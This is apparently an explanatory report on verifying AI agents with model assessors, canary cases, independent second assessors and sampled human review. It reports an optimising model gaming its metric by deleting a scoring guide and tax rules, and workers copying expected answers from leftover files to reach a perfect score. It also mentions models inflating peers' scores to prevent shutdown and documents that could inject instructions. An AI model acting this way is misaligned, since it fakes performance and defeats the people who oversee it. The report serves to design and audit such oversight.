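The rigid matching shows that a mechanical check can also be wrong. The software counted the words that appeared in both the worker's quote and the passage a human reviewer had marked, then divided by the number of words that appeared in either. A score below 0.5 failed. If a reviewer marks a 40-word sentence and the worker quotes only the 15 words that matter, the score is 15 / 40 = 0.375, and a correct answer fails.

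#### The deleted scoring guide

In an early prototype, the loop was meant to bring the code assessor's ratings closer to reference scores. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two, started at 0.96, or about one point on the five-point scale.

The optimising model then replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. Without a guide, the assessor wrote prose with no ratings. The software found no ratings, so it filled in a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. Because the original assessor had given too many 4s and 5s, the constant 3s were slightly closer to the reference scores. The measured error fell to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken version as the best.

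In an invented example, experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 3, and the assessor rates them 4, 4 and 3. The assessor's mean error is (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1. Rating every program 3 gives a lower mean error, (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, although it provides no information about any of the programs. Counting unreadable replies would have revealed the fault immediately.

#### The perfect score

In early runs of one contract-analysis suite, the reported score was 47 out of 47 cases, but the workers could open files and their workspace still held results from previous tests. When a worker found a case ambiguous, it would list the directory, open the old results and copy the expected answer.

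The perfect score showed that the worker had seen the answer key, because this suite included the accidental full-stop case, whose expected answer no honest reading of the contract would produce. After Wahi removed the file tools and the old results, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 of 47. Five other suites had also reported 100%, and their scores in clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

A model assessor decided whether each answer met the written expectation, so the 68.1% is not an exact measure of ability. Removing the tools can also cause failures. In one clean run, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the worker to read a file.

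#### The rules that the loop removed

Human reviewers recorded whether each contract clause broke the rules and wrote a comment. Software turned those decisions into labels by searching the record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the software labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled "compliant". The worker correctly flagged the omission, but the assessor followed the label and marked the flag as a false alarm. The optimising model then treated the flag as an error and deleted the tax rules from the worker's instructions. The worker's output matched the labels more closely after that, but it could no longer reliably check for missing tax clauses.

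Comparing each label with the reviewer's comment could have caught this, but rerunning the suite could not, because the deletion raised the score. The insurer's policy check has the same weakness. If an import fault marks every policy without an end date as active, the software will wrongly confirm the lapsed ones every time.

### Letting a mechanical rejection override a model

Wahi concludes that a business should demote the model assessor "from oracle to advisor". The resulting system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it:

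1. A critic model reads the failed test cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest new wording.
2. An optimising model drafts a small change to the worker's instructions. It has no tools and never sees the scoring software.
3. Ordinary software checks the draft. It rejects a draft that adds more than one example, normally allows no more than two edits, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirms that the required output format is unchanged.
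4. A "teacher" model judges matters that software cannot, such as whether a new rule is general or merely memorises a test case.
5. A coordinating agent, the only component with tools, applies the change and reruns the tests.

The system applies a change only if the draft passes the mechanical checks and the teacher approves it. It keeps the change only if the pass rate on the test cases used for tuning does not fall. The teacher's approval cannot override a failed mechanical check. In an insurance workflow, the equivalent rule is that a model may stop a payment that the database check allows, but may not release one that the check has blocked. A claims handler would need a way to correct the database when it is wrong.

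Over about fifty rounds, the gates were triggered 13 times. Six were reversals after a drop in the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. All six changes had passed the teacher's review and the mechanical checks, so only the rerun revealed the harm. Three other cases involved drafts containing instructions for the worker to read files or run commands. Two involved drafts that added too many examples, at least partly because the optimising model's instructions allowed three while the software allowed one. The last two involved the deleted scoring guide and the impossible test case.

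These counts support the rule less directly than they appear to. The mechanical checks run before the teacher sees a draft, so there is no record of how often the teacher would have approved the drafts they rejected. The deleted guide may not belong in the counts, since Wahi also reports that the loop promoted that version and that only a human audit caught it. The reruns also depend partly on a model's judgment, because in the two suites with free-form answers a model assessor decides what counts as a pass, and its errors affect R.

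The report is also limited because its only author built the system under study and used a single model family throughout. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, most results come from single runs, and outsiders cannot reproduce them because the systems are internal. Wahi defends one claim that improvements carried over to unseen cases, based on a gain of two cases (10.5 percentage points) in a reserved set of 19.

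The reference scores for software are also partly a model's opinion. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide brought no improvement, but making the assessor give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). The starting version had matched 25. The report is good evidence that these failures happen in real use, but not of how common they are or how many PROCTOR would prevent elsewhere.

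### Building known-answer cases

A known-answer case is a test case with an established correct verdict, placed among live cases to measure the assessor's accuracy. The insurer could copy a closed claim that was rightly approved, according to its records, and change the policy's end date in the copy to a week before the storm. The worker's explanation and approval stay the same. The assessor should pass the original and flag the copy.

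Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, used this paired design to test assessors of AI agents. They built 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a clean version of a run, and calculated

Δ = detection rate on faulty versions − false-alarm rate on clean versions

If the insurer's assessor flags 40 of 50 altered claims and 5 of the 50 originals, Δ is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. An assessor that flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, so strictness alone doesn't raise the score. The two versions of each claim differ in one fact, so a miss also shows which fact the assessor overlooked.

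Software must block payments on test claims and exclude those claims from the ordinary flag rate. Neither the worker nor the assessor should be able to read the correct verdicts. Test claims should also look like live ones, since a model could treat a file differently if every test customer had the same name or a perfectly tidy set of documents.

Some of the cases must stay out of any work to improve the assessor's prompt, because agreement can be lower on new cases. In Wahi's code suite, it fell from 80% on 15 directories to 51.9% on 54. If the prompt still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of that difference may come from the labels, because a model labeled the 39.

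A known answer can stop being correct. If the insurer raises its minimum claim from AUD 50 to AUD 100, an approved claim for AUD 80 changes from a good case to a bad one. Each case should therefore include a review date and the version of the rules it depends on. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of assessors that use tools, leaves out shopping and travel tasks because prices and ratings change too quickly. It also uses hand-checked labels for office-software tasks, because the scripts that compared files with a reference answer could miss details and mislabel a run.

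Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. An assessor may catch every altered date and still miss a false receipt, or a type of fraud that nobody at the insurer has thought of. A high score on known-answer cases therefore applies only to the kinds of error they contain. A later section explains how to estimate the catch rate on live claims.

### Cases that no honest system can pass

After the accidental full-stop case, Wahi began planting impossible cases deliberately, calling them canary cases. They test whether a worker has access to the answer key, not whether its work is accurate. A worker that passes one has probably seen something it should not have, so the business should investigate before relying on any other score from that run.

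The deliberately wrong answer in the key has to be impossible to guess. If the only possible answers are "pass" and "flag", an honest model can match the wrong one by mistake. The insurer could instead record in the key that the correct decision letter contains the code K7-4411, which appears nowhere in the claim or the rules. Ordinary software should check for the exact code, because a lenient model assessor might count a letter without it as a match and raise a false alarm.

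Impossible cases do not belong in the accuracy figures, or among the failures that an optimising model tries to fix. A model could pass the full-stop case honestly only by learning to flag harmless punctuation. An impossible case can also become unreliable if it circulates long enough for its answer to enter a model's training data, because the model may then produce the code without opening any forbidden file.

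A failed canary proves little, since a worker could copy the other answers and deliberately get the canary wrong. Wahi has not seen this happen but acknowledges that it could. Canaries also cannot detect an assessor that is too lenient but uses only permitted documents.

### Assessors that look things up

Some checks need more flexibility than a fixed database query. An assessor with tools can search for a document, open a file or run a program before it gives a verdict. You and colleagues describe this as a loop:

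sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and finally ŷ = g(s_T)

In this formula, sₜ is the file of what the assessor has gathered so far, aₜ is its next check, oₜ is the result of that check, and u adds the result to the file. After the last check, g turns the file into the verdict ŷ. For the AUD 250 claim, the first check might retrieve the policy's end date, and the second might retrieve the electricity company's log. Several models that each give an overall score and then vote would not meet the definition, because none has checked a particular point or used another's findings.

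In some systems, a fixed rule selects the tool used to check the work. In others, the assessor searches only when the evidence it already has seems weak. At the insurer, the second approach could fail on the claims that most need checking, because an assessor that finds the worker's explanation convincing may never open the policy database. A fixed rule that always retrieves the policy avoids this.

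Sanayei and colleagues combined free investigation with fixed checks. In their example, an agent updated a household spending report and said the work was done. The report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data retrieved during the run showed $1,832.48. An investigating model finds such figures and cites their sources. Software then retrieves each source and compares exact values. A separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage, checks statements that need interpretation. The system rejects any claim whose source it cannot find. A final step accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

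The researchers tested the system on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs, using human labels as the standard. Their main measure was F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 when both are perfect. The illustrative insurer's assessor would score 0.67. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the system scored 0.96, compared with 0.65 for an assessor that read only the agent's final response. Assessing the full set cost $298 with the system and $76 with the response-only assessor.

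On the paired cases, it flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones. An assessor that received the complete trace all at once flagged 84% and 13%, respectively. In cases where the agent's account contradicted the final state of the system, that assessor flagged the clean version more often than the faulty one, so an assessor with a complete trace still has to check the result.

Most of the benefit came from access to the right evidence. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the verification of individual claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. A business with a tight budget might therefore start by improving access. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, built both the system and these tests. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in a simulated personal-assistant setting.

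Shi and colleagues reported less impressive results when they let two models from 2025 use tools and access the environment in which agents had worked. F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentation tasks but less than 2 on database tasks, which are closer to an insurer's policy checks. Allowing the models more steps helped, but increasing their reasoning effort did not help consistently.

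You et al. compared five evidence-gathering assessors with three reasoning-only assessors on the same tests. On RM-Bench, one of the tests, the best evidence-gathering assessor scored 83.7. The other four scored between 50.2 and 66.9, below all three reasoning-only assessors. The tests supply fixed pairs of answers, so assessors have little reason to look outside the text. The assessors also used different underlying models. The results show that adding tools does not improve every assessment, but they provide little evidence of how well the assessors would check a claim against a database.

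### What still depends on judgement

An assessor with tools can check the wrong thing, accept weak evidence or misread a result. You et al. warn that its verdict may then look well supported. Suppose the insurer's assessor searches by surname, finds the customer's active car policy and records that cover is confirmed. The trace contains a real database result, which makes the mistake harder to notice than an unsupported "pass". The insurer can prevent this error by having software search by policy number. It should also give the assessor read-only access, because a customer's document could contain instructions that the model follows.

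Even accurate evidence does not settle what a rule means. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed the 65 verdicts on which their system and the human labels differed, and found that all but three were disagreements about how to read the requirement. In 48, the system had read it more strictly than people did. The insurer would face this problem if its policy covered "food spoiled by a storm" and the electricity company had cut the power as a precaution before the storm arrived. Two careful claims handlers might disagree about whether the policy covered the loss, even if every date and log were correct. Clarifying the policy would help more than searching for more evidence.

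Sometimes the evidence needed to check an assessment is missing. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, can return "abstain" as well as "success" or "fail". The verifier collects evidence until it has settled the essential requirements or reached its limit on checks, and fixed rules then combine the findings. An insurer could send abstentions to a claims handler when the policy database is unavailable or a receipt is illegible. It would have to report the number of abstentions, because an assessor that abstains on the hardest 1,000 of 10,000 claims can have an excellent record on the rest while leaving much of the difficult work to people.

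## When is a second AI model an independent check?

A second model is an independent check to the extent that it catches the mistakes the first one misses. A model from another company can still miss them if the two models tend to make the same errors, or if the workflow gives both the same misleading file or shows one the other's verdict. The illustrative insurer's assessor passed 200 bad decisions, so the value of a second assessor depends on how many of those it would catch.

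### Four kinds of independence

Two assessors can be independent in one respect and not in another.

| Kind | What it requires | How the insurer could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The two models tend to make different mistakes | Both misread the same policy exclusion |
| Information | The second assessor reads the original evidence, not the first one's verdict | Software copies the first "pass" into the claim file |
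| Instructions | A mistake in one scoring guide does not affect the other | Both guides state that the worker has already checked the policy dates |
| Authority | A flag stops the payment, whatever the other models reply | The flag goes back to the worker, which can ignore it |

Suppose the insurer rents its second assessor from a different vendor, then sends it the claim file with the first assessor's verdict attached. The second assessment is not independent, because the first verdict is part of its input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an earlier score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave it a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average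 than they did without this information. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 points for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for the two larger Llama models.

The same researchers ran a test closer to the insurer's situation, with messages from a company's compliance system. An older model had misclassified 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them when it didn't see the older model's label, but only 25 when the prompt included it. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right without a label, but switched 17 of those 167 to the wrong label when it was included.

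Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the average loss of accuracy on this second group of messages, but did not reduce the effect in a separate scoring test. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the earlier verdict out where the workflow allows it.

Keeping the information behind two assessments separate can help even when both come from the same model. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review the work. A review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored an F1 of 0.286. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 0.217.

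However, a single review in the original session scored 0.271, too close to the new session's result to rule out chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage in this comparison too, but Song Tae-Eun withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. Review in the new session also caught only 27% of the planted errors.

### How many mistakes would both assessors miss?

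Let p be the share of bad cases that the first assessor misses, and q the share that the second misses. To measure how far their misses coincide, write 1 for each bad case that an assessor misses and 0 for each one it flags. The correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros is r. The share of bad cases that both assessors miss is then

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the share that two unrelated assessors would both miss by chance. The second term adds the overlap that comes from assessors tending to make the same mistakes.

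If the insurer's two assessors each miss 40% of bad decisions, the first term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the square root is 0.24. The table assumes that a claims handler reviews every decision that either assessor flags, and that each assessor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, with the same correlation between their false alarms as between their misses.

| Correlation r | Bad decisions that both miss | Missed cases, out of 500 | False alarms, out of 9,500 |
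|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 80 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 140 | 142 |
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 95 |

The second assessor repeats every verdict of the first when the correlation is 1, so the insurer gains nothing by paying for it. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches 60 of the 200 decisions that the first assessor missed.

A second assessor's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If r were 0.5, a more accurate assessor that missed only 20% of bad decisions would leave about 89 undetected. An assessor no more accurate than the first, but with unrelated errors, would leave a similar number, 80. The insurer should therefore compare candidates by how many bad decisions they catch that its present assessor misses, not by accuracy or correlation alone.

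A business can estimate r, the correlation between two assessors' errors, by giving both the same cases with known answers. If each misses 40 of 100 altered claims, and both miss the same 28, then r = (0.28 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.5. A hundred cases give only a rough estimate, because 28 shared misses are consistent with a true shared-miss rate of about 20% to 37%.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

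*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on their errors slightly more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, and pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors.

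Later researchers measured the correlation directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for e-commerce. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six leading models on choosing the better of two answers.

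| Source | Average correlation within a family | Average correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Choosing a second model from a different family usually makes the check more independent, but the two models' errors can still be substantially correlated. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found a similar overlap among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right answer in 91% to 93% of cases, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as unrelated models would.

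If the insurer's two assessors had a correlation between 0.34 and 0.56, about 121 to 147 of the 500 bad decisions would get past both. This is only a rough guide because the researchers counted errors over whole test sets, while r in the formula concerns only the bad decisions, and none of the tests involved insurance claims.

Pairing a leading model with a weaker one gives a much lower correlation. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.07 between the leading models and five small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%. A low correlation is useful only if the second model is also accurate enough, because even a coin toss has zero correlation with every assessor.

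The overlap is partly due to cases that are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one test set and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The cause of the overlap matters little to the insurer, because a claim that is hard for both assessors gets past both.

Rewording the prompt does not help much either. Kohli tried different wording, a different order of labels and more randomness in the output, and the average correlation stayed at about 0.39 to 0.40. Having the models reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli did not test giving the assessors different tasks, such as having one check whether the policy covered the loss and the other look for signs of fraud.

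### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

The AI company Anthropic has tried having one agent supervise another in a small real business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment, run with the company Andon Labs, in which a Claude agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. Claudius had lost money in the first phase, partly because customers talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, the researchers added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets, received reports from Claudius and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers.

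After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Someone who looked only at discounts would have concluded that supervision was working well.

The manager's own rules required its approval for every financial decision. But it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic reports that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also shared a message channel, where they sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

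These results do not show how much the manager helped or harmed the business. The researchers also moved Claudius to newer models, rewrote its instructions, and gave it a customer database, better web search and a display of each item's cost. Meanwhile, the staff grew tired of pressing for deals. The researchers did not run a comparison shop with the same improvements but no manager. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money despite the manager.

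The eight-to-one ratio also has limits, because nobody established how many requests deserved approval. For example, a refund for an order that never arrived would have been justified.

Anthropic had more success with fixed procedures. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting a price, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery times. Anthropic also found it useful to add a separate agent to design custom merchandise, so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

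### Panels, rotation and mutual grading

A panel has several assessors judge the same case and combines their verdicts. To estimate how much separate evidence a panel provides, researchers use

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of assessors and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's nine models, ρ was 0.391, so n_eff was 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Five models already provided about 2.0, and at that correlation no number of additional models could take the figure above 2.6. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* also amounted to about 2.6 independent votes.

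This number measures how much the votes steady an average. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, so Kohli measured that separately. On four test sets, the panel's majority was right 72.0%, 77.7%, 88.7% and 92.7% of the time. The best single model on each set scored 71.8%, 84.2%, 91.2% and 95.5%, beating the panel on three. A business needs known-answer cases to find out which model is best before it can use that model instead of a panel. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its assessors.

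Rotation requires fewer assessments, because the assessors take turns and each item needs only one verdict. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested rotation with five models that answered 80 two-part questions and scored one another's answers. The researchers treated the ranking based on all five assessors' average scores as correct. They simulated several ways of allocating five assessments per question to each model's answers, and counted how often each method ranked a different model first.

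| Design | Share of simulations with a different top model |
|---|---|
| One assessor scores everything | 51% |
| A random assessor scores each answer | 33% |
| All five assessors score the same answer | 27% |
| Five assessors take turns on different answers | 20% |

Rotation works because every model under assessment gets an equal share of the strict and the lenient assessors. It also covers more of each model's output than having all five assessors score one answer. For the insurer, rotation would make a comparison between two workers fairer, but it would not reduce the number of missed cases, because each claim would still get only one verdict. If each of the five assessors caught 60% of the bad decisions it reviewed, 200 of the 500 bad decisions would still be missed.

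The insurer could also monitor the assessors by rotating them. If software assigns claims to them at random, each receives a similar mix of good and bad decisions. An assessor whose flag rate falls below the others' has probably become more lenient, because an improvement in the worker would have lowered all the rates. With five assessors and 10,000 claims a month, each would judge only about 2,000, so small differences could be due to chance. Rotation cannot reveal a bias that every assessor shares, and Zhu and colleagues note that such a bias also remains in their panel average.

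In mutual grading, models assess each other's work. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each write 35 questions, answer all 420 and score the other models' answers from 1 to 10. Each answer received 11 scores, so the main ranking used 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 scores. They hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and excluded the scores that models gave themselves.

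They also applied the method to two standard test sets with known answers. A model's average score from its peers correlated with its true accuracy at 0.90 on one set and 0.87 on the other. On the first set, the scores that models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at only 0.54. So the peers could rank 12 models fairly well, which is easier than judging each answer correctly. When one of the researchers graded 540 individual answers to the models' own questions, those grades correlated with the peer scores at 0.52.

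Mutual grading also gives each model a stake in the result. Margalit and colleagues point out that a model can improve its own rank by giving its competitors low scores, even if its score for itself doesn't count. The peer-preservation experiments raise the opposite concern, that models may inflate one another's scores to prevent a shutdown. The researchers did not test mutual grading when low scores had consequences, so a business should not rely on it alone to decide which worker to replace.

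### When a majority repeats a shared error

Suppose the insurer has three assessors, each of which misses 200 of the 500 bad decisions. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same decision in only about 32 of the 500 cases (0.4³ = 6.4%).

Now suppose that in 150 of the bad decisions, the worker falsely reports that it found an active policy. None of the three assessors receives the policy record, so they all pass all 150. Each also misses 50 of the other 350 at random. Their individual catch rates are still 60%, but they now unanimously pass about 151 bad decisions instead of 32. A fourth assessor with the same file would also miss the 150, but checking the policy database could catch them.

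Kohli found this pattern in real verdicts. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.02%. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong, often because they reported a contradiction where most people saw none. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority opinion of 100 people, and the test deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

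Legal questions can produce the same effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

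If the misses of the insurer's three assessors are unrelated, requiring two flags before a person sees a decision will let 176 bad decisions through, including 144 that one assessor correctly flagged. Requiring only one flag will let 32 through, but false alarms will rise from about 3 to about 282. A majority vote is therefore a poor rule for finding rare, costly mistakes when the business can review the extra flags.

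More complex ways of counting votes have brought little improvement. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that unrelated errors would have allowed. Weighting can help if a known group of assessors shares a weakness. In one test, Hossain and colleagues corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts by leaving out a group of assessors with similar errors. They had the correct answers to check against, and a business without those answers could as easily leave out the assessors that were right.

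### Blind assessment

Blind assessment protects independence of information by withholding anything that could sway the second assessor without helping it judge the claim. For the insurer, the procedure could have five steps:

1. Software builds a new file from the original sources, such as the claim form, the policy record and the weather data. It leaves out the worker's name, its past scores, the number of attempts, other agents' opinions and verdicts, and any mention of what a low score would lead to. If another agent has found a relevant fact, the file includes the source of that fact, not the agent's conclusion.
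2. The second assessor opens the file in a new session, with no memory of earlier cases or of its work with the other agents.
3. It decides the claim itself and cites its evidence, before it sees what the worker decided.
4. Software stores this decision where no model can change it, then compares it with the worker's decision and the first assessor's verdict.
5. If they differ, software checks the relevant records. A claims handler settles anything that the records cannot.

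Under this procedure, a pass from the second model cannot cancel a flag from the first. The models also do not discuss the case to reach agreement, because doing so might lead one of them to abandon a correct verdict.

Experiments support withholding each kind of information to a different degree.

| Information withheld | What experiments show directly | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
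| Author | Labels naming the author changed scores for the same work, and Margalit and colleagues found that visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others' | Hiding the name is enough, even though writing style may identify the author |
| Relationship history | Models protected cooperative peers more strongly than uncooperative ones | Removing the history would make an assessor in a real business less lenient |
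| Other verdicts | Kapetanovic and colleagues changed scores and categories by adding an earlier verdict | The effect is similar in newer models and on insurance claims |
| Consequences | Notices about the fate of the assessed model made three older assessors slightly more lenient on average | Removing such notices also works for current commercial models |

None of these experiments withheld all four at once, so the benefit of the whole procedure is an inference. The benefit of hiding the worker's decision in the third step is also an inference. The insurer could test each part separately on its stored claims.

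Hiding information cannot make two models err differently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a partly blind procedure on 300 factual claims. Two models proposed quotations for or against each claim, and software checked that the quotations were real. An auditing model then judged what each quotation established, without knowing which model had proposed it or which side it was meant to support. Software worked out the verdict from the quotations that passed the audit, or gave no verdict if the evidence was insufficient.

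When the procedure reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time. A larger auditor, or one from a different model family, did not make those verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single model that had judged the same evidence. That single model was right on 186 of the 300 claims. Replacing its verdict with the blind procedure's whenever the procedure reached one raised the total to 195, but taking the majority of five answers from the same model raised it to 196 at a similar cost. The researchers did not test a version in which the auditor could see who had proposed what, so these results do not measure the effect of blinding.

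Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The single models and the blind procedure still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps partly because the models drew on what they had learned in training. An insurer's second assessor could approve a claim in the same way when the policy record is missing from its file. Software should therefore confirm that the required documents are present before it accepts a verdict.

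## How can human review of a sample show how often the assessor is wrong?

If people check a random sample of the decisions that the assessor passed, the business can estimate how many bad ones the assessor misses. A few hundred reviews are enough for a rough figure. Detecting that the assessor has become worse takes thousands of reviews, but test cases with known answers show this with far less work. Both methods depend on human reviewers, who make mistakes and tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen.

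### Sampling the passed decisions

At the illustrative insurer, 200 of the 9,605 passed decisions (2.08%) are bad. The chance that 143 randomly chosen passes are all good is 0.9792¹⁴³, or just under 5%, so reviewing 143 passes gives the insurer a 95% chance of finding at least one bad decision. Finding one would prove that the assessor misses some bad decisions, but would not show how many. A sample of this size would typically contain three bad decisions. That result is consistent with a true rate of bad decisions among passes between about 0.4% and 6%, and so with the assessor catching between about 34% and 88% of all bad decisions.

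A 5% sample of the 9,605 passes, or 480 passes, would typically contain ten bad decisions. This implies about 200 missed cases in total, from (10 / 480) × 9,605. The assessor correctly flagged another 300, so its estimated catch rate is 300 / 500 = 60%. The 95% interval is still wide, from about 45% to 75%.

A sample with no bad decisions also puts an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of passes were bad, 300 random reviews would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of reviews. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the food-ordering agent's gate, which had caught none of 23 confirmed defects. That puts the gate's catch rate below about 13% (3/23).

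These calculations work only if software picks the cases at random, after the assessor has given its verdict. If reviewers choose cases that look suspicious, they will find more errors per case, but they can't use that error rate to estimate the rate in the remaining cases.

The sample should also include some flagged cases. Claims handlers already open all 395 of them, but they know each case was flagged and may dismiss some too quickly. If the insurer mixes 40 flagged decisions with the 480 passed ones, the auditors also check the handlers' work and cannot assume that every file is a pass.

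### Sampling costly claims more heavily

A wrong payment of AUD 20,000 matters more than one of AUD 250, so the insurer may want to review a larger share of its large claims. It then has to weight each result by the number of claims it represents, which is five where software selects one claim in five and 30 where it selects one in 30.

Suppose the 9,605 passes consist of 605 large claims and 9,000 small ones:

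| | Large claims | Small claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed decisions | 605 | 9,000 | 9,605 |
| Share reviewed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 30 | |
| Reviews | 121 | 300 | 421 |
| Bad decisions found | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Weight | 5 | 30 | |
| Estimated missed cases | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Without the weights, the insurer would calculate 15 / 421 = 3.6% and estimate 342 missed cases, which is far too many.

In this example, sampling large claims more heavily reduces overall precision only slightly. A simple random sample of 421 claims would estimate the total about equally well, but would include only about 27 large ones. The drawback is that each sampled small claim represents 30 claims, so finding six bad ones instead of five adds 30 to the estimate. Every group should have some chance of selection, because the insurer would otherwise know nothing about it.

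### Correcting the flag rate

If the insurer already knows the assessor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it can work out the true share of bad decisions from the flags alone. Let π be the true bad rate, f the flag rate, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. Flags come from bad cases that the assessor catches and good cases that it flags by mistake:

f = cπ + a(1 − π)

Subtracting a from both sides gives f − a = (c − a)π, so

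π = (f − a) / (c − a)

For the insurer, that is (3.95% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) = 2.95 / 59 = 5%, or 500 bad decisions. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model assessors. The formula estimates how many decisions are bad but doesn't identify which ones.

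The catch rate and false-alarm rate have to come from cases whose true answer is known, and an error in either affects the result. The flag rate is 3.95% in every row of this table.

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 6.0% |
| 70% | 1% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 0% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 4% | −0.1% |

A one-point error in the false-alarm rate does more damage than a ten-point error in the catch rate. The false-alarm rate applies to good decisions, and the insurer has 19 of those for every bad one. For small errors, one point in the false-alarm rate therefore matters as much as 19 points in the catch rate.

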